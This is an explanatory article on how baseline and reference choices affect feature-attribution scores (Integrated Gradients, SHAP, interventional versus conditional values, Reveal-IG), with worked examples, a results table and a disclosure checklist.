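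Questions with the same form can call for different reference groups. For an application that was "rejected rather than accepted", *Canonical Integrated Gradients* recommends accepted applications as the reference. For a case that a model classified "as positive rather than negative", the companion paper recommends cases near the decision boundary. The total in the table is −1.6 with accepted applications and −0.6 with cases near the boundary. Comparison with accepted applicants shows how the refused person differs from a typical success, while comparison with applicants at the threshold shows what separated the person from a different decision. The second comparison is probably more useful to someone who plans to apply again.

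With more than two classes, each pair has its own boundary, so explaining why a network classified a digit as 5 and not 9 requires different reference images from explaining why it classified the digit as 5 and not 4.

A reference group can also hold a feature fixed. To explain why a newborn girl's predicted adult height is unusual for girls, Hentschel would use only girls as baselines. Sex then scores exactly 0, which is right for that question. But a lender that compared women it refused only with other women would also get a score of 0 for sex, even if its model discriminated against women.

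*OperatorSHAP* (2026), which applies Shapley values to networks that solve physical equations, advises users to report the baseline with the attributions. In its experiments, zero and mean baselines did about equally well on faithfulness, so a reader couldn't tell from a good faithfulness result which baseline was used.

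## Correlated columns and impossible rows

Many columns in tabular data are correlated, but most baselines treat them as if each could change independently. Suppose an applicant is 20 and has worked for one year, and the baseline is a 52-year-old with 30 years of employment. A Shapley calculation switches columns one at a time from the baseline's values to the applicant's, so if it starts with age, the model scores a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. No such person exists, so the training data contained no such row. The model's prediction for it may be arbitrary, but it still affects the attribution scores.

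IG moves all the columns at once, which avoids this particular row. The halfway point between the two people is a plausible 36-year-old with 15.5 years of employment. But a straight path can also cross impossible regions. If the baseline is all zeros in raw units and the input is a 50-year-old with 30 years of employment, the halfway point is a 25-year-old with 15 years of employment, who would have started work at age 10.

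Expected Gradients uses real rows as baselines, but the points it interpolates between a baseline and the input can still be impossible rows. For example, a loan of 10,000 at 2% costs 200 a year in interest, and a loan of 30,000 at 10% costs 3,000. The row halfway between them is a loan of 20,000 at 6% with 1,600 in interest, but the interest on such a loan is 1,200.

### Interventional and conditional references

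Researchers have mostly argued about this problem in terms of Shapley values, which require the model's output when only some columns are known. Let S be the known columns, x_S their values in the row to be explained, and X_R the remaining columns. There are two common definitions of the output v(S):

Interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

Conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S]

The interventional reference draws the remaining columns from the data without regard to the known ones, while the conditional reference draws them only from cases that share the known values. If the analyst knows only that the applicant is 20, the interventional reference combines that age with the employment history of a random applicant of any age, and the conditional reference uses only the histories of 20-year-olds. The two are equivalent when the columns are independent. Some papers call the interventional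 reference marginal or off-manifold, and the conditional reference observational or on-manifold.

Shapley values can use either definition, but the conditional one is much harder to calculate. Few or no rows match the applicant on several columns at once, so the analyst has to estimate the distribution. The TabPFN experiment described earlier was an attempt to do this.

### A column that copies another

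In this example, the model is f = x₁, x₂ is always a copy of x₁, and both columns average zero. The row to explain is (2, 2).

| Known columns | Interventional output | Conditional output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The definitions differ only when x₂ alone is known. The model ignores x₂, so the interventional output stays at the average. Under the conditional definition, x₂ = 2 implies x₁ = 2, so whichever column becomes known first gets the whole change of 2, and averaging over the two orders gives each column 1. The interventional Shapley values are 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. IG from the baseline (0, 0) gives the same values, because the slope is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

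Weaker correlations shift the credit less. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, with standardised columns and the input (1, 1, 1). If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of ρ and x₁ is independent of both, the conditional scores are 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. The interventional scores are 1, 2 and 3 for every ρ.

In the copied-column example, IG's path runs through the points (2α, 2α), which are all valid rows because they satisfy x₁ = x₂. The scores still depend on impossible rows, because the slope for x₁ measures how the prediction changes when only x₁ changes. The model 3x₁ − 2x₂ makes the same prediction as f for every valid row, yet IG gives it scores of 6 and −4, while the conditional scores are still 1 and 1.

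Any attribution method must either produce scores that depend on impossible rows or give credit to columns the model ignores. A method that uses only the model's outputs on valid rows can't distinguish the model x₁ from the model x₂, so it must give both the same scores. But a method that gives unused columns a score of zero must score the first model (2, 0) and the second (0, 2).

### Which quantity SHAP was meant to estimate

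The dispute began with SHAP, the software package that made Shapley values popular. Its designers defined v(S) as the conditional expectation, but their KernelSHAP method draws the remaining columns independently because that is easier. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, treat this shortcut as an error that can make explanations very wrong, even for a linear model. They argue that v(S) should approximate the model's prediction as closely as possible when only S is known, and that the conditional expectation minimizes the expected squared error. They therefore extended KernelSHAP to account for dependence between columns.

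Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reply that the shortcut is the right quantity. They distinguish a person's real attributes from the numbers entered into the model. Real age and employment depend on each other, but a user can enter a new age and leave the other inputs unchanged. They argue that an explanation of the model should measure the effect of such a change, which is an intervention in causal theory. Setting one input this way breaks its link to the others, so the others keep their ordinary distribution, which gives the interventional formula. The argument requires no knowledge of the causal relations among the real attributes.

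Janzing and colleagues also use a copied column of 0s and 1s to show that conditional values can be nonzero for a feature the model ignores. They explain that this doesn't contradict the proof that Shapley values are zero for an irrelevant feature, because the proof applies to v(S), not to the model, and v(S) changes when x₂ becomes known.

Their experiments add little to this argument because the comparison is circular. They trained or simulated linear models and compared both kinds of Shapley value with each column's weight times its distance from the mean. Interventional values came closer, but as Chen and colleagues point out, that product equals the interventional Shapley value for a linear model.

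*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position, using the real-world causal links between features. If x₁ causes x₂ in the example, setting x₂ has no effect on x₁, and x₂ gets no credit. If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ changes x₁ too, and each gets half the credit. This is appealing for questions about the world, but the user has to know which feature causes the other and can't learn that from two identical columns.

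### Evidence for conditional values

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that interventional Shapley values rely on a model's output for inputs unlike its training data. They built an experiment in which the reason for each prediction is known. In a normal row, all 20 columns are noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In an outlier, the first five columns follow the opposite value from the other 15. They trained an isolation forest to detect outliers on 10,000 rows, 1% of them outliers, and it classified every row correctly.

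An explanation counted as correct if the first five columns got the five largest scores. About a quarter of the interventional explanations failed this test with minimal noise, and two-thirds failed at the highest noise level. The conditional explanations failed far less often. The interventional explanations failed more often because combining columns from different rows creates new outliers, which the detector flags.

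This is the best evidence for the conditional side, since the correct answer doesn't come from either definition. However, that answer is about the data rather than the detector. The detector does flag the combined rows, and someone who wants to know how the detector works may want the scores to reflect that.

In a second experiment, on hidden discrimination, Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of people, presumably by inferring sex from other columns. The interventional value for sex nevertheless fell to zero, while the conditional values for the two networks were similar. IG would probably also fail to show this dependence on sex, because it relies on the slope for the sex column.

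A non-zero conditional value for sex doesn't prove discrimination, though. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The model didn't use body mass index, but when they included it in the explanation, it got a substantial conditional score because it correlates with the other columns, and the scores of those columns shrank. Sex would likewise get some credit in a model that used only occupation, even if using occupation was legitimate. Chen and colleagues see the conditional score as a way to detect such indirect dependence, but note that a simple correlation analysis can also find substitute columns.

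### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the purpose. A refused loan applicant wants to know how the bank's model works, so the scores should be "true to the model", which favours interventional values. A biologist who trains a model to find genes that affect a drug's success wants to learn about the genes and has little interest in the model itself, so the scores should be "true to the data", which favours conditional values.

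The loan experiment used a logistic regression trained on LendingClub records. It replaced up to ten of each applicant's values with the column means, in the order of the scores, and measured the fall in predicted log-odds of default. Interventional scores lowered the predicted risk much more. This is close to guaranteed, because in such a model the interventional score equals the change from setting a column to its mean. The test also changes columns separately, whereas a real applicant who pays off debt changes both the debt column and the debt-to-income ratio.

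The gene case used activity measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response, calculated as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. A Lasso model, a linear model trained to use few columns, tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional values, because conditional values share credit with the genes the model left out.

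An Elastic Net, a linear model whose training spreads weight over correlated columns, did about as well with interventional values as the conditional calculation did. Fitting it took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. So a user who wants credit spread over related columns can sometimes get it by changing the model instead of the attribution method.

The distinction between model and data settles many cases but not the census example, where an auditor wants to know about both the model and its use of information about sex. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious difficulties with both conditional values, which require a further model of how the features relate, and interventional values, which require out-of-distribution inputs. For tables, Sarpong and Commey recommend using interventional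 values by default and discussing conditional ones when the correlation is structural, such as when one column is a function of another. This seems sensible for explaining a decision, provided the user checks separately for substitute columns.

IG is an interventional method. It remains one when it averages over training rows or neutral reference groups, or when it is extended to trees, because a column the model never uses still scores zero.

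### How Reveal-IG narrows each column

*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, June 2026) introduced Reveal-IG, which replaces the path of single points with a path of distributions. At the start of the path, each column can take almost any value found in the data, and by the end it is nearly fixed at the observed value.

1. It takes a pool of 2,047 other rows and starts from the distribution of each column's values in that pool.
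2. For column i, it multiplies the weight of each value z by exp(−(z − xᵢ)²/τᵢ), where xᵢ is the observed value. When the temperature τᵢ is high, all values keep roughly their original weight. When it is low, only values near xᵢ count.
3. It lowers the temperatures over 40 steps so that each column's entropy falls evenly from 99% to 5% of its original level. This reveals every column at the same rate.
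4. At each step, it builds 40 artificial rows by drawing every column separately from its current distribution, and uses the model's outputs to estimate the expected output G and its slope with respect to each temperature.
5. It multiplies each slope by the change in that temperature and adds up the products over all steps.

The score is

aᵢ = ∫ (∂G/∂τᵢ) dτᵢ

with the integral running from the starting temperature to the final one. As a small example, suppose a model outputs its only input, the pool contains 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and the observed value is 2. The expected output starts near 1. At τ = 1 the three values have weights of 1%, 27% and 72%, so the expected output is 1.71, and it approaches 2 as the temperature falls further. The score is therefore close to 1.

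Reveal-IG takes gradients with respect to the temperatures, not through the model, so it can explain decision trees, where ordinary IG gives zero. It satisfies a slightly different form of completeness, in which the scores add up to the change in expected output between the first and last distributions. Some uncertainty remains in the last distribution, so the total isn't exactly the prediction minus the average.

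Averaging also makes the scores less dependent on the function's behavior along a single line. Murphy and Shrestha put a small bump in a function of two inputs and moved it in a circle, far from the point they were explaining. IG's scores changed substantially whenever the bump crossed the straight path, while Reveal-IG's changed less.

The method still produces impossible rows because it draws each column independently. The early steps again combine an age of 20 with 30 years of employment. In the copied-column example, it gives x₂ no credit, as IG does. Weighting whole rows instead would keep the columns consistent, but lowering the temperature of x₂ would then narrow x₁ as well, and x₂ would get half the credit.

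### Results on three regression datasets

Murphy and Shrestha tested the method on small networks that predict bicycle rentals, Californian house prices and wine quality, with up to 1,000 test rows each. IG used the training mean as its baseline. Directional insertion reveals the columns from highest score to lowest, then in the opposite order, and measures the gap between the two prediction curves. A large gap means that the signs of the scores are informative. Sufficiency keeps the top 20% of columns and comprehensiveness replaces them, and both measure the absolute change in the prediction. Instability is the largest change in the scores when the input moves slightly. The table gives 95% intervals.

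| Dataset and method | Directional insertion (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Instability (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike Sharing, IG | 0.819 ± 0.044 | 0.514 ± 0.036 | 0.641 ± 0.040 | 6.441 ± 0.369 |
| Bike Sharing, Expected Gradients | 0.636 ± 0.050 | 0.486 ± 0.032 | 0.706 ± 0.041 | 38.358 ± 0.860 |
| Bike Sharing, KernelSHAP | 1.010 ± 0.044 | 0.378 ± 0.024 | 0.848 ± 0.044 | 4.122 ± 0.093 |
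| Bike Sharing, Reveal-IG | 0.973 ± 0.046 | 0.367 ± 0.024 | 0.817 ± 0.043 | 2.474 ± 0.137 |
| California Housing, IG | 2.229 ± 0.081 | 0.534 ± 0.039 | 1.011 ± 0.051 | 13.891 ± 0.635 |
| California Housing, Expected Gradients | 2.125 ± 0.084 | 0.535 ± 0.033 | 1.053 ± 0.054 | 28.091 ± 0.663 |
| California Housing, KernelSHAP | 2.348 ± 0.083 | 0.448 ± 0.027 | 1.018 ± 0.050 | 8.582 ± 0.179 |
| California Housing, Reveal-IG | 2.183 ± 0.088 | 0.525 ± 0.036 | 1.074 ± 0.054 | 6.790 ± 0.347 |
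| Wine Quality, IG | 1.371 ± 0.065 | 0.704 ± 0.043 | 0.894 ± 0.057 | 5.493 ± 0.233 |
| Wine Quality, Expected Gradients | 1.116 ± 0.064 | 0.726 ± 0.048 | 0.852 ± 0.058 | 18.808 ± 0.310 |
| Wine Quality, KernelSHAP | 1.505 ± 0.068 | 0.638 ± 0.042 | 1.008 ± 0.064 | 3.932 ± 0.059 |
| Wine Quality, Reveal-IG | 1.438 ± 0.065 | 0.665 ± 0.044 | 0.928 ± 0.061 | 2.188 ± 0.102 |

Reveal-IG clearly beats IG on the bicycle data. On the other two datasets, their intervals overlap on every measure except instability. KernelSHAP has the better figure in seven of the nine comparisons that don't concern instability, although only its lead in sufficiency on California Housing exceeds the intervals. (All methods explained the same rows, so a paired comparison might separate them more sharply.)

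Reveal-IG's clear advantage is stability, but stable scores aren't necessarily right. LIME was the most stable method on the bicycle data, at 2.012, but the worst at directional insertion. Expected Gradients may look worse than it is because it averaged only 64 random training rows. Drawing a new sample for each calculation would change the scores even if the input stayed the same.

None of these measures tests how a method handles correlated columns. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness replace values with the training mean one column at a time, which can produce impossible rows. This kind of replacement also suits KernelSHAP.

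Reveal-IG took about 1.5 seconds to explain one bicycle prediction, compared with 1 to 3 milliseconds for IG and KernelSHAP. Murphy and Shrestha treated every column as numeric. They suggest a categorical version that would compare categories by equality, but did not test it. For a housing column, this version would start from the categories' frequencies and shift weight towards the observed category, so every artificial row would have a valid entry in that column.

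### What authors should disclose about a baseline

Scores for one prediction can thus differ because of the baseline, the reference for unknown columns or the path, and a reader who sees only the scores can't tell which. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. Several items concern the baseline directly:

- the baseline itself, or the distribution that supplied the reference rows and the number of rows
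- the meaning of an absent feature, which can be interventional, conditional or a single fixed reference
- the path and the number of steps, or the way the method sampled combinations of features
- the random seeds and the variation between runs, if the method samples
- any known problem that applies to the data, such as correlated columns

One example is a credit model with 14 columns. The report lists 1,000 training rows as the reference and identifies the attribution values as interventional. It also includes a warning that these values understate the joint effect of income and the debt-to-income ratio, which have a correlation of 0.71.

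Sarpong and Commey consider dependence on the baseline a fault only when a study leaves the baseline unstated or presents the scores as the only correct ones. They also advise checking that two methods explain the same output with the same reference before reporting that they disagree.

The checklist is a proposal, and no standards body has adopted it. Its item on baselines is also not specific enough for tabular data. An author can satisfy it by writing "zero baseline", but the meaning of zero depends on the column's scaling. The author should also give the baseline in the original units and the encoding of any categorical columns.
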